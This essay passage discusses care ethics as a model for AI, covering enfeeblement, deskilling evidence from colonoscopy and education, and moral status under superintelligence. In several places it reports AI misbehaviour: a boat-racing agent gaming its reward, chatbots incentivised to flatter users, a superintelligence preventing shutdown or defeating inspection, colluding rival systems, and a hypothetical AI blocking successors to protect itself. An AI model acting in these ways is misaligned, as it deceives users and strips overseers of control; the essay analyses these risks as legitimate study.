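### Can it resist "wealth-care"?

In her opening lecture at a conference on Civic AI in Oxford in March 2026, Tronto urged people to think of AI as an institution rather than a tool, because a system whose purpose is to extract wealth can only appear to care, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference*. She asked whether Civic AI could resist the demands of "wealth-care", her term for a society that puts caring for wealth ahead of caring for people.

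Tang replied by describing an online experiment in which hundreds of people each taught an AI agent their views, and the agents then negotiated. The agents agreed on publicly owned computing power, open-source software and data that people can take with them. These may be good policies, but the companies that would lose money from them didn't have to consent. The question was whether Civic AI could withstand such companies, and an agreement among agents doesn't show that it could.

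In Tokyo a few months later, Tang explained the difficulty better. A company that funds its chatbot through subscriptions has a reason to make it flatter users so that they keep paying, and one that relies on advertising has a reason to keep them online. Tang wants a different source of funding for AI that serves whole communities, but so far this is more a hope than a plan. The companies with the most capable systems are also spending more than any village or school could.

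### What if the system is far more capable?

Tang and Green say that care suits AI because it assumes inequality from the start. They compare the AI to a gardener who works thousands of times faster than the plants grow and has to adjust to their pace. But plants can't inspect or dismiss a gardener. In the same conversation, Tang says that a provider loses its incentive to be attentive if the imbalance of power becomes too great and people have no other provider to turn to. A single superintelligence would be the extreme case.

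Each of the safeguards becomes weaker as the gap grows. People can inspect a system only if they understand what they find, and a much more intelligent system could give them complete, accurate records that nobody could follow. They can contest a decision only if they can tell it was bad. The power to shut a system down doesn't depend on understanding it, so that power might last longer, but Sparrow's opponent is by definition a machine that can prevent a shutdown. The rebellions that Narayan describes worked partly because the rulers were human and could be frightened, outnumbered or shamed.

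The conference report concludes from working examples that there is no technological barrier to Civic AI. That is believable for note-taking software, or for a watch that alerts carers when its wearer may be having a seizure, but nobody has shown that it is true for a system that outthinks the community it serves.

Tang would answer that nobody should build such a system, and calls the image of a benevolent governor above society one of the most dangerous ideas in technology. Sparrow agrees, though he draws on Pettit where Tang draws on the image of a garden. Civic AI is mainly a proposal for what to build instead. It could fail if even one company or government built the governing system anyway, because a village's *kami* would be too weak to counter it.

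Another possibility is to have several very capable systems, each able to stop the others. That would at least restore some choice, because people treated badly by one system could turn to a rival. They would still depend on the rivals' goodwill and on the systems not making a deal with each other. Similarly, a small country between two empires can keep a good deal of freedom until one empire wins or the two agree to divide it.

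## Does being cared for make people less capable?

A father who ties his daughter's shoelaces gets her to school on time. If he teaches her to tie them herself, they may both be late for a month, but after that she won't need his help. Good carers both meet people's wants and support their growth, depending on the person. A man with a broken wrist also wants someone to tie his laces, but he has nothing to learn from struggling with them.

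Enfeeblement is the loss of skill, initiative or concern in people who have too much done for them. It differs from paternalism because it can happen without anyone overriding their choices. An AI system could do whatever people asked and let them switch it off at any time, yet leave them unable to manage without it. That would undermine the safeguards that Tang and Green rely on, because villagers who had forgotten how to run their own affairs could hardly risk shutting their system down.

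### How machines learn what people want

In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) says that methods of training AI have moved step by step towards something like a caring relation. In reinforcement learning, the oldest method he discusses, engineers write a reward function that scores what the machine does in each situation. The machine starts by acting at random and learns by trial and error to score as highly as possible. Christian compares this to a superior who sets incentives and a subordinate who follows them.

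It is hard to write a reward without loopholes. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, since this was simpler than describing good racing. The boat left the course for a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing, and circled there indefinitely. Children find loopholes too. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and she began force-feeding him water. Christian points out that in families the carer sets the incentives, and uses them only as a short-term tactic.

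Around the turn of the millennium, researchers developed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what a person does, infers what reward he seems to be pursuing, and adopts it as its own. A team at Stanford used this method to teach a model helicopter stunts that human pilots had demonstrated. Christian compares the relation between person and machine to that between teacher and apprentice. He also sees part of care in it, because the machine takes on someone else's goals, as Noddings's carer does. But the machine can learn only from what people can demonstrate, and a frail woman can't show a robot how to get her out of the bath.

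In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody could describe a backflip in numbers or steer the robot through one, but anyone could recognise one, so the system repeatedly showed a person two video clips and asked which was closer to a backflip. After a few hundred comparisons, in about an hour, the robot was landing good backflips. Companies then applied the method to language by paying people to choose between pairs of answers, training a model to predict those choices, and using its predictions as the reward for a chatbot. Christian says such a chatbot gives whatever answer a focus group would approve of most, which he calls a sort of democratic notion of care, "for better or worse".

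All three methods give the machine better information about what people want, but none measures whether people are becoming more capable. If the people comparing answers prefer a finished essay to a useful hint, the chatbot will learn to write essays instead of giving hints.

### Forster's Machine

Christian illustrates the danger with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". People live alone in small rooms and see each other only through the Machine, which supplies everything they need. When Vashti tells her son Kuno that she feels unwell, an apparatus drops from the ceiling, takes her temperature and cools her forehead. The Machine's handbook says that parents' duties end when a child is born. Babies who look too strong are killed, on the grounds that an athlete would never be happy in such a life.

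Christian draws two lessons from this. Carers must accept people as they are, and not get rid of those whom their kind of care doesn't suit. They must also help people to look after one another and, where possible, to stop needing care. Kuno begs his mother to visit him in person, but she comes only briefly and has little sympathy for him. Christian thinks the two have lost the ability to support each other because the Machine has met so many of their needs automatically.

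The Machine eventually fails. In the ending, reprinted in HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (10)* (2015), the hum that Vashti has heard since birth stops, and the silence alone kills thousands of people. She stumbles against the button that opens her door. The door still works because it has its own simple hinge, and it opens onto a tunnel leading to freedom. But the tunnel is full of people, and she shrinks back.

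In Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "The Veldt", an automated house ties the children's shoes and paints pictures for them. The father removes the picture painter so that his son Peter will learn to paint, but Peter says he doesn't want to do anything except look, listen and smell. Christian uses the scene to argue against the hope that people will take up the arts once machines do their chores. Fiction isn't evidence that they won't, and many people who own labor-saving machines, such as washing machines, do paint.

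Care that never leads to independence isn't always a failure. Gopnik describes how parents turn a child into someone able to make her own decisions. That account doesn't fit a dying man, but Christian says a hospice carer can still prepare him for an experience that will be his own.

### When should a carer say no?

Supporting someone's growth sometimes means refusing what he asks for. A system that learned only by watching a compulsive gambler would conclude that he wanted to gamble, and would help him do it. Christian suggests four possible grounds for refusing:

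1. The carer has aims of her own, which may outweigh the other person's. A parent doesn't want her child to be electrocuted, whatever he wants to push into the socket. Chatbots refuse to help with bombs because other people object to bombs.
2. The person's future self would be grateful. An adult may be glad that his parents limited his sweets.
3. The person's own aims conflict, and the carer serves the higher ones.
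4. Some things are good or bad for people whatever they want. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that wanting something and liking it depend on different systems in the brain.

Christian doesn't choose between these reasons for refusing, but they have different implications when a student asks an AI to write her essay. The carer's own aims could justify almost any refusal, including a selfish one. The student's future gratitude is also unreliable, because it depends partly on what the AI does now. If she never learns to write, she may be grateful that she never had to. Her conflicting aims provide a better reason, since she presumably took the course to learn something. The AI could remind her of that and offer to comment on a draft.

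An objective standard of what is good for people would also cover Peter, who doesn't want to learn anything. But someone would have to set that standard, which brings back the problem of paternalism.

### Passengers on a cruise ship

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this danger human enfeeblement. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he feared that people would gradually lose the knowledge needed to run their civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He returned to the idea and to Forster's story in an essay on what might follow if AI research succeeds.

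*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) recommends building machines that are uncertain what people want and have to keep finding out. Such a machine would generally let people correct it or switch it off. Even if it knew nothing about their preferences, it would act to give them more options. Russell doesn't think this design is enough to prevent enfeeblement. The machines might offer to stand back so that people exert themselves, but exertion is tiring. People might therefore build machines that are a little more helpful than is good for people, which Russell considers a very slippery slope.

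His argument requires only that people choose a slightly easier life each time someone offers it. It doesn't depend on the machine being unkind or the public being deceived. Russell also worries that a machine could gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Vashti, for example, has almost no wishes that the Machine can't meet.

A philosopher at Berkeley thinks Russell has the right danger but has missed the worst part of it. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people could lose their capacity to care as well as their skills. By care, Rousse means being involved with people and projects that matter to one, more than feeling affection. It consists of skills that fade without practice, and he describes four:

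1. *Receptivity* is the ability to be struck by something one wasn't looking for. People fall in love before they have worked out whether it is a good idea, and a dating app that offers a menu of suitable partners leaves less room for this.
2. *Articulation* turns a vague sense that something is wrong into words that other people can act on. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women to recognise and organise against how men treated them at work.
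3. *Commitment under uncertainty* means staking oneself on a person or a cause without any guarantee. A system that always recommends the best option gives people less practice at this.
4. *Coordination* includes making requests and promises and putting things right after a failure. If AI agents arrange everyone's diaries, nobody has to ring a friend and apologise for cancelling.

Rousse thinks a system enfeebles people when it takes away their chances to practise these skills. He wants designers to move from "catering" to caring. For example, an AI might ask a man what is bothering him about his job before it offers to write his resignation letter.

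Rousse explains Vashti better than Russell does, because Vashti has forgotten how to live without the Machine and has also stopped caring enough about her son to want to see him. Whether people in general would change as she did is an empirical question, and Rousse offers no measurements. Executives have long had secretaries draft their letters, and they don't seem to have stopped caring about their companies. Rousse also says caring, in his sense, is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their business too. So people who kept all four skills would not necessarily treat each other well.

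### Doctors who look for polyps

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 but used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent in 795 examinations before the change to 22.4 per cent in 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence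 interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be quite small or alarmingly large.

The study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and Zhou warns that the patients may have differed in ways it didn't record. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference can't explain the fall. But the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

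A Norwegian trial points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more:

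| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Without it, they did about as well as they had at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), so the trial could have missed a modest loss or gain.

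When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors still had it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may therefore be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied much on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. Adenoma detection rates in the rooms without AI held steady, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls the Polish result only a "signal", which seems right for one before-and-after study.

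Patients may benefit as long as the AI is working. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at hospitals that got AI and fell slightly at the others. An accompanying editorial warned that AI might hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee had to work without it.

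### Learning with help

Beginners may fail to acquire a skill in the first place. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half were also told to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors, the skill that someone supervising an AI programmer would most need. The trial was small and covered one task, but because the groups were assigned at random, the AI is the most likely cause of the gap.

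Experienced workers can also forget what they once knew. Lenharo reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

Whether help makes people less capable seems to depend a great deal on how it is designed. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave teachers' hints and held back the answers, and some without AI. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor version scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the group that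 had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the tutor version did about as well as that group, so the hints prevented the harm without improving later results.

Reviews of the wider research give a similar but less definite picture. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found 20 papers with strong evidence about cause and effect. Students usually did better while they had access to AI, but results were mixed when they had to work without it. Tools that took students through the reasoning looked more promising than those that simply gave answers.

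The November update of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026) raised the count to 52 papers. Only five of them were new studies of students in American schools, and the update warned against generalising from them. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that some uses of AI looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

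Some larger research syntheses reach favorable conclusions about AI in education, but Sawchuk's *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (2026) reports that these syntheses are deeply flawed. According to Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026), students who hand over mental work to AI may gain time to explore ideas, or may skip the struggle that would have taught them something.

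### Conversations that people liked

Besides exam results, Rousse is concerned with how people form their own views and speak for themselves. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, studied this in 1.5 million conversations with the company's AI model, Claude. They used AI to sort the conversations, which protected users' privacy, and looked for cases in which Claude might lead people to believe something false, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

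Severe cases were rare. The researchers found a serious risk of false belief in about one conversation in 1,300, and of acting against one's values in about one in 6,000. The rates were higher when people discussed relationships or how to live. Some users asked Claude to write a whole message to a partner and then apparently sent it word for word. This is close to Rousse's worry about articulation.

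People rated these risky conversations higher than other conversations. Ratings were lower than usual when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or judgements, and some users said they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. So a company that trained a model simply to win approval might teach it to disempower people.

The researchers could see only what users typed, so they mostly measured the risk of harm and couldn't tell whether anyone became less capable. A shy man who sends an apology that Claude wrote may learn how to apologise, or he may ask Claude for another one next month.

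The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can just write it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it but also show that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

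This is a sensible test, and it leaves the decision mostly to the person. It draws on Christian's ideas about conflicting aims and a future self, and it shares their weakness, which is that reflection works best for someone who still remembers what she might have wanted instead. Peter, for example, could reflect for a week and still endorse the house that ties his shoes. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues found also show that Claude hasn't always met the aim stated in the constitution.

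### If the help never stopped

Everyone in these studies relied on AI for only part of life. The Polish doctors still examined patients without AI on some days, and the Turkish pupils still had teachers. The longest of the AI studies lasted a few years. A superintelligence might do nearly everything for people from birth, and then no older generation would be left to teach the skills again. The losses could be much worse than any researchers have measured. They could also be smaller, because a system that capable might teach far better than the AI tutor the Turkish pupils used and might notice early when someone was losing a skill.

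Some lost skills may not matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they don't need to, because the technology can now deal with many of those complications. His example is less reassuring about the skills doctors need to check AI, because a doctor who can no longer find adenomas can't tell when the AI has missed one.

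Even that skill may lose its practical value as machines improve. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. Given that gap, patients might do better if doctors interfered less. Rousse would still see a loss if people no longer cared enough about anything to try it for themselves. None of these studies tested for that loss. Researchers might do so by following people who let an AI write their apologies and checking whether, a year later, they were slower to notice that they had hurt someone.

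## Which dependent beings would humans resemble?

A carer has different duties to different kinds of dependents, so it matters which kind people under a superintelligence would resemble. For example, losing a skill by relying on a helper matters less to a woman of ninety than to a schoolboy. Geoffrey Hinton compared humans in this position to babies. They might have more in common with ageing parents, domesticated animals or adults with lifelong disabilities.

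| Dependent | What the carer owes | Who speaks for the dependent | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child | Protection, teaching and growing freedom | The parents at first, then more and more the child | The child grows up and no longer needs the care |
| An adult with a lifelong disability | Lasting support, given in the way she wants it | She does, or someone who knows her well | She has a good life with the support in place |
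| An ageing parent | Help in return for past care, and respect for an adult's habits | He does, then someone he has chosen | He goes on living in his own way as his strength fails |
| A domesticated animal | Freedom from cruelty at least, and perhaps a place in society | People who watch what it does | It lives well by its own standards, useful or not |

### Children and disabled adults

A parent may overrule a small child because the child can't yet judge for himself but one day will. The parent's authority shrinks as the child grows. Adults under a superintelligence would probably never catch up with it, however well it taught them, so if it claimed a parent's authority over them, it would never have to give that authority up.

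The political philosopher Will Kymlicka and the independent researcher Sue Donaldson discuss the United Nations conventions on children and on people with disabilities in their lecture *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (2014). They read both conventions as treating these groups, including small children, as members of society who have a right to help shape its rules as well as a need for protection.

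The adult with a lifelong disability is a better match, because nobody expects her to outgrow her support. Eva Feder Kittay's daughter Sesha has a good life if she enjoys her days, whether or not she ever needs less help. But Sesha lives among people who can inspect her carers, replace them and pass laws about them. If all of humanity depended on a superintelligence, no abler humans would be left to do this. Doulia relies on the wider society to support carers and dependents, and that society would be dependent too.

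Humans would also still have every normal human ability. In Kittay's terms, much of their dependence might be created rather than inevitable, because it would come from the world the superintelligence had built. Most people think that able adults may run institutions too complex for children and some cognitively disabled adults to take part in. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* suggests that far more capable beings might claim the same right and introduce political arrangements that ordinary people couldn't follow. A superintelligence that treated humans as a decent society treats disabled citizens would have to provide the equivalent of ramps, perhaps by keeping some courts and councils simple enough for people to run.

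### Does making an AI give humans a claim on it?

A son who looks after his mother owes her something he wouldn't owe a stranger, because she once looked after him. He also has to respect the way she has run her life for sixty years. If she has always eaten supper at nine, he shouldn't move it to half past five for his own convenience. When she can no longer decide for herself, the person she chose to speak for her should base decisions on what she used to want.

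Comparing humanity to a mother in her son's care gives it more dignity than Hinton's comparison does, and it reflects the fact that people made AI and taught it most of what it knows. But the mother is losing her abilities, while humans would keep theirs and only be overtaken. Her son will also be responsible for her for just a few years, whereas humanity might need care for as long as it existed. People born later would have had no part in raising the AI that cared for them.

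Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, doubts that a superintelligence would feel any such debt. He suggests that people came to care for their parents in societies where the old passed on knowledge and wisdom, and that an artificial being need not share this habit. Neither its designers nor humanity as a whole could then expect special treatment for having made it. He offers this as speculation, without evidence. It also concerns only what a superintelligence would believe, so humans might have a good claim even if the superintelligence ignored it.

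Humanity's claim to a superintelligence's gratitude looks weak in any case. People usually owe gratitude to someone who benefited them out of concern for their good. A farmer who has children to help with the harvest has less claim on them than a father who wanted them to do well, and companies build AI mainly to do work. Making a superintelligence would not benefit it if it had no welfare, and if it did, it might have grievances about how its makers had used it. Van Belle drafts a scorecard that rates humanity highest for the money it has invested in AI and poorly for the quality of the training data and the purposes of the systems. Investment seems a poor reason for gratitude when the investors expect a profit.

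Humans would have a better claim to an AI's care if they had raised it well. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) propose that developers raise an AI roughly as good parents raise a child. Developers would begin with strong guidance, hand over decisions in stages as the AI showed it could cooperate, and negotiate with it instead of giving orders. Mossakowski and Grass admit that this carries considerable risks, but think that trying to keep control forever is more likely to provoke a rebellion. Shakespeare's King Lear took a similar risk when he gave his kingdom to his daughters while he was alive, and he discovered their ingratitude only when he could no longer take it back.

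### Two oxen in Vermont

Bill and Lou were oxen who ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. After Lou injured his leg, Bill refused to work in a yoke with another ox. The college decided to kill them both and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A nearby sanctuary offered to keep them at no cost, but the college declined because retired oxen would go on eating and emitting greenhouse gases without doing any work. It also said the oxen would find the move too stressful.

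Kymlicka and Donaldson think the college owed Bill and Lou more than kindness. Humans took animals like these out of the wild, bred them to depend on people, put them to work and left them with no immediate way to live on their own. Kymlicka and Donaldson argue that justice requires a society to make domesticated animals full members, just as it does for human beings brought in as a servant caste. As citizens, the animals would have rights to health care, safe work and retirement, and people would have to count their interests as part of the common good.

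An ox can't vote or say what it wants, so Donaldson and Kymlicka use the idea of "dependent agency" to explain how it could take part. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers had used the idea for people with severe cognitive disabilities. Someone who can't express or pursue her own idea of a good life unaided may still do so through people she trusts, who learn to read her gestures, sounds and moods. In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka mentions dependent agency alongside guardianship and trusteeship as ways of giving a say to those who can't speak for themselves.

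For animals, this means offering real alternatives and watching what each one does. If they could choose safely, many horses might spend less time with people, and many dogs might spend more. Kymlicka and Donaldson contrast this with animal welfare research, which often takes the purpose of the relationship for granted. A researcher may compare stress hormones in pigs kept in pens and in stalls without asking whether the pigs want to be there. A superintelligence could likewise measure how contented people were under arrangements it had chosen, without ever offering them others.

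They read Bill's refusal as a wish to retire with his friend. That may be right, or he may have disliked the new ox. *Political Agency, Citizenship, and Non-human Animals* accepts that domesticated animals should be citizens but denies that they are responsible political agents. The distinction seems fair, since Bill could show that he didn't want to plough but could hardly have had a view on how the college should be run.

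Humans can have such views and explain them, which is the most obvious way they differ from oxen. A superintelligence that understood human language wouldn't have to guess what people wanted from their behavior, but it could still discount what they told it. The college claimed to listen to its oxen, and the interpretation that suited it best was that they would rather die than move. Bill and Lou at least had defenders as capable as the college's officials, whereas people under a single superintelligence would have no defenders as capable as it was.

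The history would also differ, because humans bred oxen to be dependent but might come to depend on a superintelligence by accepting its help gradually, for convenience. The first generation could hardly complain that it had been captured, but their grandchildren might have a better case because, like calves, they would have been born with no other way to live.

### Kittay, Singer and McMahan

A carer has duties to a dependent only if the dependent matters morally. Kittay has had to defend her daughter's moral standing against philosophers who base such standing on mental capacities. Peter Singer holds that favouring humans merely because they are human is a prejudice like racism, and calls it speciesism. Jeff McMahan gives special protection to persons, defined as individuals with higher capacities such as self-consciousness or the ability to act for reasons.

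A participant's report in Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008) describes meeting both men at a conference that year, and gives Singer credit for staying through two days of a largely hostile one. McMahan's example there was a squirrel. Most people think it worse to kill a human being than a squirrel, and anyone who doesn't believe in souls has to find some other difference between them. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, develops the problem with a case about organ transplants:

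1. Most people think it permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human adult.
2. Nobody thinks it permissible to kill a human being whose mental capacities and potential are no greater than the chimpanzee's, even to save several people.
3. If the chimpanzee's limited capacities are what make it permissible to kill the animal, they should make it permissible to kill the human being too.
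4. So either some other difference between them matters, or one of the first two beliefs is wrong.

McMahan thinks nobody has yet found the other difference. His argument doesn't have to count against disabled people, since one could give up the belief about chimpanzees instead. The philosophers who first made such comparisons wanted to help animals, and took it for granted that disabled people had full standing. McMahan says that anyone who campaigns for the rights of severely disabled people should, to be consistent, become a vegetarian. He also admits that questioning the standing of severely disabled people could lead to worse treatment of a group that has often suffered neglect and cruelty.

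Kittay replies partly by questioning whether there are human beings of the kind McMahan describes, since it is hard to measure what someone like Sesha understands. In *When Caring Is Just and Justice Is Caring*, she also observes that other disabled people don't want a disability like Sesha's attributed to them.

Kittay's deeper objection is that McMahan looks only at what an individual can do. She thinks that Sesha's standing comes from her place among other people, as somebody's daughter and a member of a human community. *I’m the mother I am thanks to my daughter’s disability* describes the first Mother's Day after Sesha left home, when Sesha, with an aide's help, handed her mother a basket of handmade gifts and looked very pleased when her mother gushed over it. The basket was a Mother's Day present because of their relationship, which a list of Sesha's abilities would leave out. That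 point doesn't depend on Sesha looking pleased, which McMahan could say animals can do too.

The two sides also disagree about how much weight to give firm convictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, Kittay is among those who would not let any argument change their belief that painful experiments on people who can't consent, and won't benefit, are terribly wrong. McMahan thinks even such beliefs must be open to criticism, especially when they conflict with our other beliefs. Singer gives them no special authority. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (2016) argues that neither Kittay's theory nor McMahan's adequately supports its author's conclusions, which rest instead on convictions about who belongs among moral equals.

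That seems true of one point in Kittay's theory. A chimpanzee is also some mother's child, so Kittay has to appeal to membership of the human community to distinguish humans morally from chimpanzees. Other humans may find this reason enough, but McMahan can fairly ask why anyone outside the community should accept it.

### If someone stood above us

McMahan imagines "supra-persons", genetically enhanced beings who live longer than we do, can enjoy higher levels of welfare, and have mental capacities that exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of any animal. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that people may kill one innocent person only if there is no other way to save about a thousand others from murder. It might then be permissible to kill one of us to save 950 supra-persons, or 900. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 of us, or even 2,000.

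These numbers are conservative, since most people would kill a chimpanzee to save one human. If supra-persons were as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, and reasoned as we do, they might kill one of us to save one of them.

Allen Buchanan denies that greater abilities of this sort would bring higher moral status. He thinks full moral status has a threshold, and that all beings above it have equal status, however much their abilities differ. In his view, a being meets the threshold if it can answer for what it does by giving and responding to reasons. Humans already differ a great deal in this ability, but people don't conclude that the lives of better reasoners are worth more. If status instead rose with ability, humans would rank below any being that reasoned better.

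McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about beings who merely have more of what we have. But supra-persons might have some new capacity, as self-consciousness was once new. For example, they might directly experience another person's pain while reflecting on it from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. That could create a second threshold above ours. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that people who hold views like Buchanan's are committed to a higher threshold for radically enhanced persons. McMahan says his speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea of one threshold, with all humans above it and all animals below, "too congenial to be true".

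Buchanan's threshold also leaves some humans out. In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status*, David DeGrazia explains that for Buchanan a dog has some moral standing because it can feel, but only persons have full and equal status. DeGrazia doubts that the least mature persons are much more accountable for reasons than the cleverest animals. A baby isn't accountable at all, and Sesha may never be. If humans defended themselves against a superintelligence by pointing to their ability to give reasons, their argument wouldn't protect Sesha.

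### Could Kittay's answer bind an outsider?

Kittay's view includes her daughter Sesha as some mother's child, but a superintelligence would be nobody's child. McMahan notes that if species membership affected moral status, supra-persons of another species could use theirs to claim a higher status than ours. He adds that a severely impaired supra-person might have the mind of an ordinary human adult. We would then be in the position of chimpanzees, because other supra-persons would presumably protect that individual as one of their own and feel free to sacrifice us, even though we had the same capacities.

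Kittay could answer that outsiders can respect a bond they don't share. A nurse with no family of her own can see that her patient is somebody's daughter, and treat her better for it. Perhaps a superintelligence could see this too. But a farmer who takes a calf from its mother can also see that the calf is her child. If everyone who can recognise the bond between mother and child is obliged to respect it, then humans are obliged to respect it in cattle.

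Humans might instead gain standing through a relation with the superintelligence itself. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* argues that most people with profound disabilities are persons, and that any who are not persons still deserve equal consideration because of their special relation to persons. Standing of this kind would be insecure for humans if their relation with the superintelligence could end, as a dog's relation with its owner ends when the owner dies.

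Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) offer a better answer, although they developed it for animals. They hold that the capacity to feel is enough to give animals certain basic rights, and that other duties come from particular relations with them. This capacity is also a threshold, but it is low enough to include Sesha and every baby, and a being of any intelligence could see that humans meet it. If a superintelligence then made people dependent on it, it would also owe them a place in its society. Accepting this view would require most people to stop eating meat, so they can't dismiss it as too convenient for them.

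### The Shepherd Test

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose to judge a superintelligence by how it treats weaker agents. They work at IBM Research and call their proposal the Shepherd Test, after the shepherd who protects his flock and sometimes kills a sheep. The test scores an AI from 0 to 1 on how far it:

- uses weaker agents for its own goals,
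- controls what they do,
- cares for them when it gains nothing directly by it, and
- gives priority to its own survival.

One version of the proposed experiment would put a capable robot in a house with a simple cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that malfunctions and an artificial pet that needs charging. The capable robot would earn rewards only for how well the household runs. Researchers would see whether it frees the cleaner or lets the pet's battery run down to save energy, and would ask it to justify its choices. There are no results yet.

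The pass mark is odd because an AI must score well above 0.5 for use, control and self-preservation, but for care it needs only to reach a minimum somewhere within a limited range. A robot that looked after the other three and exploited none of them would fail. Bouneffouf and colleagues also write that an AI that passed would see the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it, which is hard to reconcile with this scoring. Green Mountain College would probably have passed, since it cared for two oxen for ten years, controlled and used them, and gave a moral justification when it decided to eat them.

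The household would still be a useful place to test an AI if the researchers gave high marks for care and restraint. But a robot that ignored a broken toy might have correctly understood that toys don't suffer. The researchers would learn more from its conduct if the weaker party could be harmed and the robot had something to lose by helping.

Van Belle suggests that a superintelligence might treat weaker beings well because it expects to meet a still more capable successor one day and hopes the successor will treat it as it treated humans. He calls this "recurprocity" and has high confidence in it. But the successor would have to know how the superintelligence had treated humans and choose to copy it, and a superintelligence that worried about being in a weaker position might prefer to stop anyone from building a successor.

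## Is care a better model than reciprocal friendship?

Van Belle's superintelligence would treat people well in the hope that its own successor would treat it the same way. Neither a carer nor a good friend needs such a hope. Care easily looks better than friendship if the friends are the sort Aristotle described as merely useful to each other.

Van Belle lists some relationships that might be partial precedents for how a superintelligence should treat people, including those between parents and children, humans and animals, and humans and visiting aliens. Friendship isn't on the list, perhaps because friends are usually roughly equal. But friendship has an advantage over the relationships with children and animals, because neither friend is in charge of the other.

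### Six differences

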